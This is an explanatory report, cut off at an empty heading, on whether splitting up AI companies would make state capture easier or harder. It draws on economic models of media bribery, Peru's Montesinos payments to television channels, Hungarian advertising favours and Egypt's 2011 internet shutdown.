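# Whether a fragmented AI industry is easier for a state to capture than integrated giants

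## The question and the two opposing arguments

Private companies build and run nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a few of those companies are among the largest in the world. Some scholars of competition law want to split them up, so that one company would design chips, another would run data centres and a third would train models. They usually cite concerns about prices, innovation and corporate lobbying. A split would also change how easily a government could take control of the industry, but people disagree about whether it would make this easier or harder. Some argue that a break-up protects the public because a government would have to win over many owners instead of a handful. Others argue that it removes the only companies with enough lawyers, revenue and public standing to refuse a government's demands.

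### What capture means

In this dispute, a state captures a private firm when it gains effective control over what the firm does, whether or not it owns the firm. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a survey from mid-2026, treats outright seizure as the extreme end of a range and focuses on who holds a model, who may release it and who has the final say over its use. A company can keep its shareholders and chief executive but lose control of one product. For example, a government might direct a firm's military work and leave its consumer business alone.

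"State capture" usually means that firms control the state, whereas this report is about the state controlling firms. In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Sitaraman and Narechania warn of the usual kind, in which a few dominant AI companies would gain outsized political influence through lobbying. In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*, Sitaraman (2020) borrowed James Madison's argument from *Federalist* No. 10 that where many groups want different things, no one of them can take over the government. That may well be right, but it doesn't address what happens when the government pressures firms.

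A firm's refusal to cooperate with the state is not always a good thing, either. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* on how technology companies answer police and intelligence requests, points out that the discretion companies use to protect users' privacy also affects whether the police solve murders and find missing people. A firm is captured when the state decides for it, whether or not the decision is a good one.

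### Size, number and integration

An AI product depends on several kinds of business, which people in the industry describe as a stack. Sitaraman and Narechania count four layers: hardware (the chips), cloud computing (data centres that rent out computing power), models (the trained systems and their data) and applications (what the user sees). They trace a question typed into ChatGPT through all four, as they stood in the GPT-4 era. ChatGPT was the application and GPT-4 the model, both from OpenAI. The model ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on processors that Nvidia designed and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company made.

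One or a few firms dominate most of these layers. According to Sitaraman and Narechania's 2023 figures, Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for AI graphics chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only supplier of the machines that print the smallest circuits. A firm in ASML's position is a chokepoint because all the others depend on it, so whoever controls it has a hold on them too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud layer, and Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) adds that switching cloud providers can be difficult and costly.

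Vertical integration is one firm's owning several layers. Google is the clearest current example. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reported that it now sells them to customers as complete systems. It also runs one of the three big clouds, trains the Gemini models and offers them to the public in an app with a billion users. That last figure comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which put the quarterly revenue of Google's parent company at $127.6 billion, $30.7 billion of it from the cloud business. (Even Google is not integrated all the way down, since it relies on outside factories to fabricate its chips.)

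Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents the kind of computing infrastructure that Google owns. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) found computing deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX in the prospectus for the company's share offering, and total commitments of at least $542 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion, based on the same prospectus. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, competitors, investors and customers, and Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own computing needs first. It plans to address this risk with data centres of its own, under a plan called Anthropic Direct, but it will lease these too, from partners who secure the land and power and manage the buildings. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to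 $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compared the $482 million that the prospectus says Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with its $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun.

Anthropic is large but unintegrated. Fortune (2026) gave its valuation in June as $965 billion, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand. ASML is also unintegrated, yet it has no rival in its line of business. The question as usually posed therefore combines three properties that can vary independently: how big a firm is, how many firms there are, and how many layers each firm owns.

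The same confusion affects proposals for reform. Structural separation is a rule that forbids one firm to own more than one layer. Applied to Google, it would produce a chip company, a cloud company and a model company. There would be more firms, but the number of companies able to train a leading model and the number of big clouds would stay the same. Only a break-up within a layer, such as splitting one model company into two, would change those numbers. "Fragmented industry" here means many separately owned firms within a layer, across layers or both. The separated firms need not be weak. Google's cloud business earned $11.1 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua, which is nearly as much as Anthropic's total revenue in the previous quarter.

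Separate ownership may also matter less than it appears to, because the state can combine the capacities of different firms through orders, contracts, pressure or ownership, a process called re-aggregation. The state could, for example, reserve computing power at one company, license a model from another and direct the two as if they were one firm.

### What a government can use, and what it can ask for

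Governments have four main levers: legal orders, purchases, informal pressure and ownership. A legal order forces a firm to comply. According to the Cairo Review, the 2023 American executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to make developers of powerful models share their safety-test results. With purchases, the government pays for what it wants or threatens to stop paying. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described how US agencies buy smartphone location histories from data brokers without a warrant, subpoena or court order (CSIS 2023). Informal pressure, or jawboning, involves no binding order. An official telephones, appeals to the firm's patriotism and perhaps reminds it that the government regulates it. Ownership gives the state a shareholder's say. The US government already holds a stake in the chip maker Intel,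 and in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in stakes in the leading AI developers.

How much the number of firms matters depends on what the government wants from them. Some demands, called capability demands, need only one willing supplier. A mayor who wants the streets cleared of snow needs one contractor with a plough, even if nine others refuse. Military use of AI is largely a demand of this kind. The Pentagon, for example, said in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, about three months after breaking with the company over the military use of Claude (Fortune, 2026).

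A suppression demand works only if every firm that could supply the targeted product complies. A mayor who wants to keep an embarrassing newspaper out of town has to persuade every newsagent not to sell it. Only the firm that holds the relevant data, key or network can meet a firm-specific demand. Police who want the recording from the camera above a jeweller's door must deal with that jeweller, however many others the town has. Apple fought a firm-specific demand in 2016, when it was ordered to help unlock an iPhone.

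Suppose there are *n* firms and each refuses independently with probability *r*. A capability demand fails only if all of them refuse, which has probability *r*ⁿ. A suppression demand fails if at least one refuses, which has probability 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A firm-specific demand fails with probability *r*, whatever *n* is. If *r* is one half and there are three firms, the capability demand fails one time in eight and the suppression demand seven times in eight. With ten firms, the capability demand fails about once in a thousand attempts, and the suppression demand nearly always.

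Much of the dispute is about the assumptions in that calculation. Defenders of large firms think that *r* falls when firms get smaller. For suppression demands, *r* can fall a long way before the advantage of having more firms disappears, since ten firms that each refuse only 19 percent of the time defeat the demand as often as three firms that each refuse half the time. For capability demands, *r* would have to rise to 81 percent for the ten firms to match the three. The assumption that firms decide independently is also doubtful. A statute that binds everyone, or one rival's well-publicised punishment, can push all the firms in the same direction, so that ten firms may behave much like one.

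### The two arguments

The case for large integrated firms starts with the expense of refusing a government. A refusal can mean years in court and the loss of public contracts, and a company needs ample revenue from elsewhere to bear that. Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) describes how the dominant American technology companies resist by insisting on full legal procedure, litigating hard, designing products that make surveillance more difficult, and rallying legislators and the public. According to *Cooperation or Resistance?*, they also have legal standing, knowledge and money that an individual user lacks, and they can tell an ordinary request from an aberrant one because they receive orders from every level of government. Sitaraman, who rejects the argument for large firms, summarizes it as the claim that a firm with monopoly profits can afford to lose a customer, while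 firms with thin margins may come to depend on whoever will buy. Integration also helps, because a company with its own chips and data centres doesn't rely on suppliers that the government could approach. Anthropic relies on several. The Cairo Review cites public reports that Amazon's cloud arm alerted US officials to a possible way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, in the episode in which the government temporarily restricted access to it. On this view, splitting every giant by layer would put every model company in Anthropic's position, most of them without its money.

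One argument for fragmentation is that an official who wants an industry's cooperation would much rather deal with three chief executives than with three hundred. *Cooperation or Resistance?* quotes the legal scholar Tim Wu's worry that a government dealing with so few companies can "indulge its temptation to play Big Brother", and gives the example of AT&T, whose partnership with the National Security Agency after 2001 gave the agency access to an enormous amount of internet traffic through a single company. Giants also have more to lose by refusing. The Cairo Review lists chips, power, permits, procurement and access to foreign markets among the things for which leading AI developers need the government's support, and a firm with business in every layer gives an official more ways to apply pressure. Among many firms, some will hold out because their owners have odd convictions or want to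 stand apart from competitors. Sitaraman made that point about Beijing's hold over American companies that want Chinese customers. Applied to a company's own government, it means that some firm in a large group will usually have less to fear, or more to gain, from refusing. A government that captures an integrated giant also gets the chips, the data centres, the model and the users at once. In a fragmented industry it has to assemble those pieces itself, and each further company it approaches brings in more people who might leak or sue.

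### The evidence

Governments have only recently had much reason to press AI companies, so most of the evidence comes from related industries such as television, telephones and internet access. The useful cases have a record of what the government demanded, which companies were involved and what happened. As a group, they also need to vary in the number of firms and the kind of demand. Peru's television channels, Egypt's internet providers, American phone and internet companies, Apple, China's technology firms and Anthropic meet these criteria.

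None of these cases is a controlled test, because no government made the same demand of the same industry before and after a break-up, and firms of different sizes also differ in many other ways. *Cooperation or Resistance?* lists several influences on a company's response that have little to do with market structure, such as recent bad publicity, how it stores its data, and whether it makes money from devices or from user data. The record is also skewed, because quiet compliance can stay hidden for decades. Western Union kept giving US intelligence agencies copies of international cables for thirty years after the Second World War, with no legal basis, until a Senate inquiry exposed the arrangement in 1976. A quiet refusal that an official accepted would be even harder to find. The known cases therefore probably overstate how often government pressure ends in open conflict.

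## The price of buying silence: economic models and Peru's television channels

Economists have studied how governments win over private firms most closely in the news business, where a government usually wants silence. This is a suppression demand, so if every firm refuses with a fixed probability, having more firms makes it more likely that at least one will refuse. But real owners compare the government's offer with what they could earn by refusing, which depends on what their rivals do. Besley and Prat (2006) modelled this comparison in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* and found that having many owners still protects the public, even if none of them has any principles. Later economists found conditions under which the result reverses. Peru is a good place to test both findings because its intelligence chief kept receipts for his bribes.

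### Why silence costs more than lost sales

In the model, a politician is up for re-election and voters can't tell whether she is good or bad. If she is bad, the country's *n* news outlets may all obtain the same proof, which they can publish or withhold but can't fabricate. Outlets that publish split an audience worth *a* equally, so each of four earns *a*/4 and one that publishes alone earns *a*. If even one outlet publishes, every voter learns that she is bad and they vote her out. Before publication, she privately offers each outlet money or favours in return for silence. Staying in office is worth *r* to her (here a sum of money, not a probability of refusal).

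A favour costs the politician more than it is worth to the owner. To give an owner something worth 1, the politician has to spend τ, the transaction cost. τ is high where prosecutors and legislators monitor public spending, and low where a minister can help an owner by signing a document.

If she paid each outlet only for the sales it gave up, silencing a hundred newspapers would cost no more than silencing one. If all *n* outlets would otherwise have published, each loses *a*/*n* by staying silent, so the total bill is *n* × τ × *a*/*n* = τ*a*, which doesn't depend on *n*.

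That price is too low, because of what an owner can work out from receiving an offer. Buying only some of the outlets is useless to the politician, since the rest would publish and she would lose anyway. She therefore makes offers only when she means to buy every outlet, and the owners know it. An owner who turns her down can expect to be the only one with the story and to earn *a*, so he won't take less than that. Every other owner reasons in the same way, and she has to pay each of them as though his were the only newspaper in the country. One outlet costs her τ*a* and all of them cost *n*τ*a*. She pays if that is no more than office is worth, so she can capture the industry only when

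*n* ≤ *r*/(τ*a*).

Suppose that *r* is 100, *a* is 10 and τ is 2. Each outlet's silence then costs the politician 20. Silencing five outlets would cost 100, which is everything she would gain from office, so she is only just willing to pay. Silencing six would cost 120, so she offers nothing and all six publish. Each of the six then earns 10/6, or about 1.7, whereas each of the five would have received 10. The owners would earn far more in the captured industry, and they stay independent only because silencing all six would cost the politician more than she would gain.

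Besley and Prat also consider a politician who can offer only access, such as an exclusive interview, rather than cash. Access is worth less to each outlet when more rivals share it, so a larger number of outlets again makes capture harder.

They then let new outlets enter the market at a cost. Cheap entry protects the press because more outlets open than the politician can afford to silence. But where entry is expensive enough for capture to succeed, some outlets will open to sell their silence. Suppose proof of wrongdoing turns up half the time and an outlet costs 2.5 to set up, with the other numbers as before. An honest market would support two outlets, each expecting to earn 2.5. The captured market supports five, because each expects a payment of 10 half the time. Having many outlets is therefore poor evidence of a free press. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (2026) describes captured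 systems that keep dozens or even hundreds of outlets while eliminating journalism that seriously challenges those in power.

Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the top five newspapers had more than 75 percent of the market, the head of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years, against 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also worse in the countries with concentrated newspaper markets. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and don't read it as cause and effect. The causation could run the other way, since a ruler who has been in power for a decade has had time to put the newspapers under the control of allies.

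### Owners with other businesses

The transaction cost depends heavily on the other businesses an outlet's owner has. Until 2003 the carmaker FIAT's group controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers. A government could please FIAT by restricting imports of Asian cars, subsidising new cars or building roads, and Italian governments did all three at various times after the war. Both papers had a reputation for supporting whichever party was in power, or at least for not attacking it. Besley and Prat therefore expect outlets in larger business groups to be cheaper to influence than independent ones. They expect state-owned outlets to be the cheapest, and private ones with many shareholders to be the most expensive.

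A favour of this kind may cost the politician very little, because taxpayers or rival firms bear most of the expense. In the worked example, lowering τ from 2 to 1 raises the number of outlets she can buy from five to ten, and at a τ of one half she can buy twenty. Owners' side businesses can thus cancel the protection that many more outlets would otherwise give. *A More Perfect Media* (2025), a report by the American campaign group Free Press, makes a similar complaint about the United States. Media companies there depend on merger approvals and licences, and some belong to groups with billions of dollars in federal contracts for services from building rockets to supplying AI.

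A large firm's other businesses therefore help it refuse only if the government controls little of their revenue. A newspaper owned by a chain of bakeries can refuse more easily than one owned by a road builder, which is likely to depend on government contracts.

### When more outlets are cheaper to buy

Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020), in *The Price of Silence*, kept most of this model but changed two assumptions. First, one outlet no longer informs everybody. Only a share α of voters look for political news. The rest read a single outlet for its sport or gossip, and learn of the scandal only if that outlet publishes it. The politician needs just half of the voters to stay uninformed, so she can sometimes leave a few outlets free. Second, profit rises more than proportionally with audience, because it equals audience raised to a power δ. If δ is 2, an outlet with half as many readers as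 its rival makes a quarter of the profit.

Let *k* be the number of outlets that the politician silences and *f* the number that she leaves free. Her total cost is

*K* = *k* × [(α/(*f* + 1) + (1 − α)/*n*)ᵟ − ((1 − α)/*n*)ᵟ].

The expression in square brackets is the bribe for one outlet. It starts with the profit the outlet would make by refusing the bribe and publishing, in which case it would share the interested voters with the *f* free outlets and keep its ordinary share of everyone else. The profit from staying quiet is then subtracted, because the outlet keeps its sport and gossip readers either way.

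Trombetta and Rossignoli set α to 0.4 and δ to 2 in their simulation. With those values, any free outlet informs the interested 40 percent of voters, so the politician can let only another 10 percent find out. That is one-sixth of the remaining 60 percent, so she has to silence at least five-sixths of the outlets. She has to silence them all if there are five or fewer, but she can leave one alone if there are six.

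That one free outlet makes the others much less expensive to silence. In an industry of five, a bribed outlet that broke its silence would reach 52 percent of voters instead of 12 percent, and its silence costs 0.256 (where 1 is the profit of an outlet that reaches everybody). In an industry of six, it would share the interested voters with the free outlet and reach 30 percent instead of 10, and its silence costs only 0.08. The politician buys five outlets in both industries, but her bill falls from 1.28 to 0.40.

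Running the formula for other numbers of outlets, and then switching off each of the new assumptions in turn, gives these total costs:

| Outlets | She can leave some free, δ = 2 | She can leave some free, δ = 1 | She must silence all, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.80 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.98 | 16.48 |

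Under both assumptions, a hundred outlets cost less than a tenth of what three cost, and the total approaches zero as the number of outlets grows. If office is worth 1, the politician can afford to buy an industry of up to three outlets, or of six or more, but not one of four or five.

Trombetta and Rossignoli point out that the cost collapses only with both changes. If a single free outlet is enough to ruin the politician, the cost rises with every outlet, as Besley and Prat found. If profit is merely proportional to audience, the cost doesn't collapse, but with these numbers it never rises above 2, so a politician who values office at more than that can buy off an industry of any size. Being able to ignore some outlets is therefore enough to cap the protection that comes from having more outlets, even if small outlets' profits are proportional to their audience.

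Some evidence supports the assumption about profits. Trombetta and Rossignoli cite Cagé's finding that a new competitor cut an existing French local newspaper's circulation by nearly 20 percent and its revenue by 38 to 43 percent. With a δ of 2, a 20 percent loss of readers would mean a 36 percent loss of revenue, close to what Cagé found. Trombetta and Rossignoli also show that when outlets differ in size, buying many small ones is cheaper than buying a few big ones with the same combined influence.

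A politician may also be able to leave some outlets free because she doesn't need their readers' votes. In *Product Diversity and Ethnic Fragmentation* (Gennaioli, 2008), a country's language groups can't read each other's newspapers. The politician needs the votes of only half the population, so she buys the newspapers of enough groups to reach that half and ignores the rest. Such a country may have many newspapers, but few compete for the same readers. Prat later gave a similar warning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*. He imagined a country with six news sources, one of which is the only source for half the population. Audience figures for each type of media look evenly balanced, but whoever controls that one source controls all the news that half the population gets.

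There is little direct evidence on how the number of outlets affects capture, and it is mixed. According to Trombetta and Rossignoli, one study of Italian towns found that sitting politicians were more likely to win re-election after new newspapers arrived, which fits their model better than the older one. The result would also make sense if more newspapers made mayors behave better. A 2016 review of the field concluded, mostly from indirect tests, that competition reduces capture.

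### What Montesinos paid

Alberto Fujimori was president of Peru from 1990 to 2000, and Vladimiro Montesinos ran the national intelligence service for him. Montesinos bribed judges, politicians and media owners, and kept signed receipts, written contracts and videotapes of the bribes. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to reconstruct the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to secure Fujimori a third term. They found that he paid the owner of a television channel about 100 times what he paid a judge or a politician.

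| Whom he bribed | Typical payment per month | Total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | 10 of the 69 opposition members of Congress |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges (a rough estimate) | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court |
| Owners of the main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels | Every widely watched channel |

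McMillan and Zoido explain much of the gap by how easily Montesinos could replace the people he was buying. Fujimori's party was ten seats short of a majority, and far more than ten opposition members were willing to be bought, so a congressman who asked too much risked losing the deal to a colleague. Montesinos bought twelve who switched parties and five more who stayed in their own parties as informants. Channel owners could not undercut each other, because Montesinos needed all of them. Any one of them could do him serious harm by broadcasting the truth, even if he had paid all the others. In Besley and Prat's model, every outlet has this bargaining power.

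Other explanations are possible. Channel owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars a month wouldn't have interested them. Montesinos also had more to fear from television, where most Peruvians got their news and millions could see the same scandal at once. The prices don't show how much each cause mattered, but they are inconsistent with the simplest model, in which owners are interchangeable and every outlet gets the same bribe. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month, about three times as much as Channel 2.

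No court would have enforced these deals, so Montesinos made them self-enforcing. He paid in monthly instalments, which gave owners a reason to keep complying. Channel 2's contract required it to give him a letter of credit equal to each month's $500,000 payment, and he would destroy the letter once the channel had done what it promised. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 percent a day, rising to 5 percent after a week. In exchange for the money, he could review each day's news before it aired, and the channel could broadcast nothing about candidates or politics without his written approval. The videotapes deterred both sides from breaking the deals, since they could ruin Montesinos as well as the people he paid.

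Much of the payment was in favours instead of cash. Montesinos pressured judges to help Channel 5 in a lawsuit, and he persuaded a bank to refinance about $13 million that Channels 2 and 4 owed it. The state became the country's biggest advertiser and let media companies work off unpaid taxes by running free government advertisements. The owner of Channel 13 dismissed a popular commentator in return for business help and favourable treatment in court. In the model's terms, Montesinos's transaction costs were low because he controlled so much of the state.

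Montesinos also punished one owner who refused. In 1997 Baruch Ivcher, an Israeli-born Peruvian who owned most of Channel 2, began broadcasting investigations into torture by the intelligence service and into Montesinos's income. The government stripped him of his citizenship, and the law barred foreigners from owning a television channel. A compliant judge then handed control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later told a reporter that he had turned down $19 million six months before he lost his citizenship.

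In both models, an owner who refuses loses only the bribe. If he also expects a punishment that costs him *p*, he will accept *a* − *p* instead of *a*, and the politician can buy up to *r*/(τ(*a* − *p*)) outlets. In the earlier example, a punishment worth 5 doubles the number from five to ten. If every owner believes the threat, she never has to carry it out, so it need not harm her. Montesinos did have to carry out his threat, and it hurt the government. Crowds protested in Lima, the US House of Representatives condemned the government, and Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after it took up the case. This damage helps to explain why Montesinos kept paying the other owners when he could have tried to expropriate them all.

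Peru also gives some support to the view that weak firms sell more cheaply. The television channels were deep in debt, which reportedly made their owners open to bribes. *El Comercio*, a financially healthy newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898, never sold its coverage. But Montesinos may not have tried very hard to buy it. He scoffed at its print run of 80,000 and said he was worried instead about Channel 4, which had two million viewers. *La República*, whose print run he put at 20,000, also stayed independent.

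### The channel he left out

Montesinos bought all five private broadcasters and one of the two cable news services. He didn't buy the other, Channel N, which most Peruvians couldn't afford and which had only tens of thousands of subscribers. The politician in Trombetta and Rossignoli's model behaves in roughly the same way, paying for the outlets with large audiences and ignoring those that seem too small to affect an election.

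In September 2000, two opposition congressmen obtained a tape of Montesinos handing $15,000 to another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to change sides. They showed it at a press conference, and Channel N broadcast it over and over. Activists set up large screens in the streets for people without a subscription. Montesinos warned the owners of the other channels that they would fall with him, but they started showing the tape too. The government collapsed, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

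On this evidence, Trombetta and Rossignoli's model matches how Montesinos chose which channels to buy, and Besley and Prat's matches what happened after he failed to buy Channel N. Trombetta and Rossignoli assume that people who don't look for political news stay with their usual outlet whatever other outlets report. But the Kouri tape was sensational enough to bring these viewers to Channel N, which grew from a small outlet into a large one within days.

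Even so, a free outlet had not been enough to bring down Fujimori's government before. *El Comercio*, *La República* and the magazine *Caretas* had criticised it for years, but readers had found it hard to tell true accusations from false ones. By the time the tape appeared, the economy was weak and Fujimori had just won an election that was widely regarded as rigged. McMillan and Zoido compare Peru with Ukraine, where recordings released the same year implicated President Leonid Kuchma in serious abuses. Thousands of people protested, but he stayed in power.

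Channel N offers evidence for both large firms and fragmentation. It was tiny, and it survived because there were enough channels for Montesinos to overlook one. It also belonged to *El Comercio*, whose owners were solvent and cared a great deal about their reputation, and McMillan and Zoido think he may have wanted to buy the channel and failed. Its parent company strengthened it without giving Montesinos an obvious hold over it. We can't tell from Peru whether twenty channels would have stopped him, because the country had only a handful and he had plenty of money. His bookkeeper said the intelligence service was receiving $8 million to $9 million a month in 2000, well over twice what he spent on television.

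### Advertising favours in Hungary

A government can buy favourable coverage with advertising instead of cash bribes. Szeidl and Szucs (2017), in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, compared where Hungary's state-owned and private companies advertised. In 2011 the business group of Lajos Simicska, a former roommate of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, bought the free newspaper *Metropol*. State-owned companies raised *Metropol*'s share of their newspaper advertising from 20 to 50 percent in one month, while private companies hardly changed theirs. The readers can't have changed that fast, so the most likely explanation is a favour to the owner.

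Simicska and Orbán fell out in February 2015. Simicska's two papers' share of state companies' newspaper advertising dropped from 60 to 20 percent, and his main daily began to cover government corruption about as often as its left-wing rival did. Friendly media then passed to several investors with no close business ties to one another. Besley and Prat's model suggests that a government would prefer a single owner, who is simpler to deal with. But the Hungarian government had just lost a large part of its friendly press by falling out with one man, so a group of smaller allies may have looked safer, though it isn't certain that the government planned the change. Some of these owners may have supported the government out of conviction, since Szeidl and Szucs (2021) estimated that owners' ideology mattered as well as the exchange of favours.

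The earlier version of the study also estimated τ. Giving a connected owner $1 of benefit through advertising cost the Hungarian government about $1.90. The government went on granting these favours for years, even though they were wasteful at that price.

### What carries over to AI companies

Both models are about silence, so they apply to AI companies only when a government needs all of them to withhold something. It might want no chatbot to discuss a corruption case, or no developer to reveal a flaw in a system the police use. Trombetta and Rossignoli's model fits the chatbot example better, since a government could ignore chatbots that few people use. The example of the flaw is closer to Besley and Prat's model, because once one developer has published the flaw, anyone can repeat it.

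One willing supplier can satisfy a capability demand, so the bargaining works the other way round. If a ministry wants a model to sift through intercepted messages, and six companies would each charge a different price, it can hire the one that charges least. A seventh company could lower that price but not raise it. Peru's congressmen were in the same position as these companies, and they could be bought cheaply.

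The effect also depends on how the industry is split. In both models, *n* counts rivals that could reach the same audience. Splitting Google by layer wouldn't add any, so it wouldn't create the extra holdouts that Besley and Prat rely on. In Trombetta and Rossignoli's model, silence becomes cheap when the audience is divided among smaller firms, but a split by layer would leave the chatbot's users with one firm. Their warning applies to splitting one AI developer into several. It may apply strongly there, because training a leading model costs much the same however many customers it has, so profits probably rise faster than the number of users.

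A split by layer would mainly affect τ. The government could no longer reward a company for keeping its chatbot silent by giving its cloud business a contract, or threaten to take such a contract away. This is the best argument for separating the layers under the economic models, but governments also buy AI models directly, and a lawful purchase is a much easier way to reward a company than a bribe that both sides have to hide. A model company that earns most of its income from the defence ministry would be easy to influence even if it owned no other business.

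The reward for refusing is harder to apply to AI companies. A newspaper that breaks a scandal gains readers because they can see that it has the story and the others don't. If several chatbots quietly leave something out, their users may never notice, and the one that still answers may gain few new customers. Business customers may notice and still stay, because moving to another supplier is expensive. In either case *a* is small, and the state can buy silence cheaply however many companies there are.

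In both economic models, the outlets can publish without relying on suppliers, so the politician has to deal with each one separately. Peru's channels were less independent, since two of them owed money to the same bank and Montesinos could help both with a single deal. Many AI companies rent their computing power from the same few clouds. A government that wanted to silence several of them might not need to pay any of them if it could persuade the cloud company they share to cut them off.

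## Egypt's internet shutdown in 2011: many providers, few connections abroad

Early on 28 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government disconnected the country from the internet for five days, cutting off more than 20 million people. This was a suppression demand, because any provider that stayed online could have carried news of the protests and calls to join them. Egypt had 214 internet service providers, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012). In Besley and Prat's model, a government would have to buy off each one at a high price. The Egyptian government got nearly all of them offline in less than an hour, apparently without paying anyone.

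### Twenty minutes after midnight

A network can receive traffic from the rest of the internet only while it announces routes, which are public notices of the addresses it can deliver to. A provider without its own link abroad pays a larger provider, called its upstream provider, to carry its international traffic. When a provider withdraws its routes, its cables and servers keep working, but the rest of the internet can no longer reach its customers.

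*Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) reconstructs the night from public records of these announcements. At 10 p.m. Cairo time, 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses were reachable from abroad. Over the next two hours, 236 of them disappeared. About 2,500 more disappeared in the 20 minutes after 12:12 a.m., and by 1:30 a.m. only 176 remained.

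Three companies accounted for most of the loss. According to a count CircleID published the next day, Telecom Egypt, Link Egypt and Etisalat Misr had announced 2,225 of the country's 2,903 routes, or 77 percent, and their combined total fell to 133 overnight.

James Cowie, chief technology officer of Renesys, a company that monitored internet traffic around the world, reported that night in *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011) that the routes had all disappeared at virtually the same moment. According to Scientific American's *How Was Egypt's Internet Access Shut Off?*, a closer look showed that Telecom Egypt went first, followed by Raya, Link Egypt, Etisalat Misr and Internet Egypt, an average of about three minutes apart. An automatic switch would probably have taken them all down together, so Cowie inferred that an official had telephoned each company and told it to turn off its connection.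 An engineer could then have done so by changing a line or two of settings.

Dainotti and colleagues are more cautious and conclude only that the main decisions were closely synchronised. Routers sometimes delay these messages and their clocks don't agree exactly, so the order in which the routes disappeared doesn't prove the order of the decisions.

### The building on Ramses Street

The 214 providers sold access to the public, but only a handful controlled the capacity to carry traffic abroad. *Egypt Leaders Found 'Off' Switch for Internet* (Glanz and Markoff, 2011) describes a building at 26 Ramses Street in Cairo where five large network companies that together provided most of Egypt's international capacity connected to the cables. The building was also the main connection facility of Telecom Egypt, the state-owned operator, which owned virtually all the fibre-optic cable in the country.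 Its competitors had to lease capacity from it.

Glanz and Markoff therefore attributed the shutdown mainly to the government's physical control of the links. HuffPost's *Data Casts Doubt on Glanz and Markoff's Egypt Kill Switch Theory* objected that the providers went offline one by one, which suggested that the government needed private companies to cooperate. The campaign group Human Rights First wrote to ask Egypt's ten largest providers why they had complied, and only one had replied when the article appeared.

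Both accounts may be right. Two anonymous sources told Glanz and Markoff that Vodafone was extremely reluctant to shut down. Officials warned the company that if it refused, the government would cut it off through Telecom Egypt's network, which would take much longer to reverse. Refusing would not have kept any customers online and would probably have lengthened the outage. The government could get providers to comply by telephone because they knew it had another way to cut them off.

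The law also favoured the government. *Connectivity status for Egypt* (Eubanks, 2011) relayed to other network engineers Vodafone's public statement that the authorities had the right to order mobile operators to suspend service and that the company was obliged to obey. Cowie told the International Business Times that no company would risk its licence by refusing. A court later fined Mubarak and two of his ministers $91 million for the shutdown, and they appealed, arguing that they had acted lawfully. Vodafone was a rich multinational with customers in many countries, the kind of firm that defenders of large companies expect to resist, but its money was of little use because its licence required it to comply and it didn't own the cable.

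Small firms were no better able to resist the shutdown. Ahmed ElShabrawy, whose company served 2,000 subscribers from a town outside Cairo, had a driver bring him $7,000 of satellite equipment and was back online within days. But security officials were asking what he was doing, and he didn't dare reconnect his subscribers.

One provider, Noor Data Networks, stayed up and kept all 83 of its routes, with Telecom Italia as its upstream provider. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange and two large banks. Cowie guessed that either Noor had ignored the call or the government had agreed to spare it so that the markets could open. HuffPost took Noor's survival as a hint that other companies could have refused as well. An exemption seems more likely given who Noor's customers were, but the routing records can't show which explanation is right.

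Noor stayed online for just under four days. According to Freedom House, activists had begun to use its connection from an office in Alexandria. On the evening of 31 January, all 83 of Noor's routes disappeared almost simultaneously. The government had tolerated Noor, which had less than 3 percent of the country's routes, until protesters started using it. Peru's Channel N also became dangerous to the government only when large numbers of people started watching it, but Noor leased its capacity from larger Egyptian providers, which had already obeyed the government.

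The shutdown didn't save Mubarak, who resigned on 11 February, and it may have sent more people into the streets. Providers still depended on the Ramses Street building after he left. *Egypt Internet Outage* (Mitchell, 2025) reported that when the building caught fire in July 2025, four competing networks each lost more than 80 percent of their traffic. Telecom Egypt's own network was unharmed and gained traffic. The fire had no political purpose, so it shows more clearly than the shutdown how separately owned companies can fail together because their networks meet in one place.

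### Counting the phone calls

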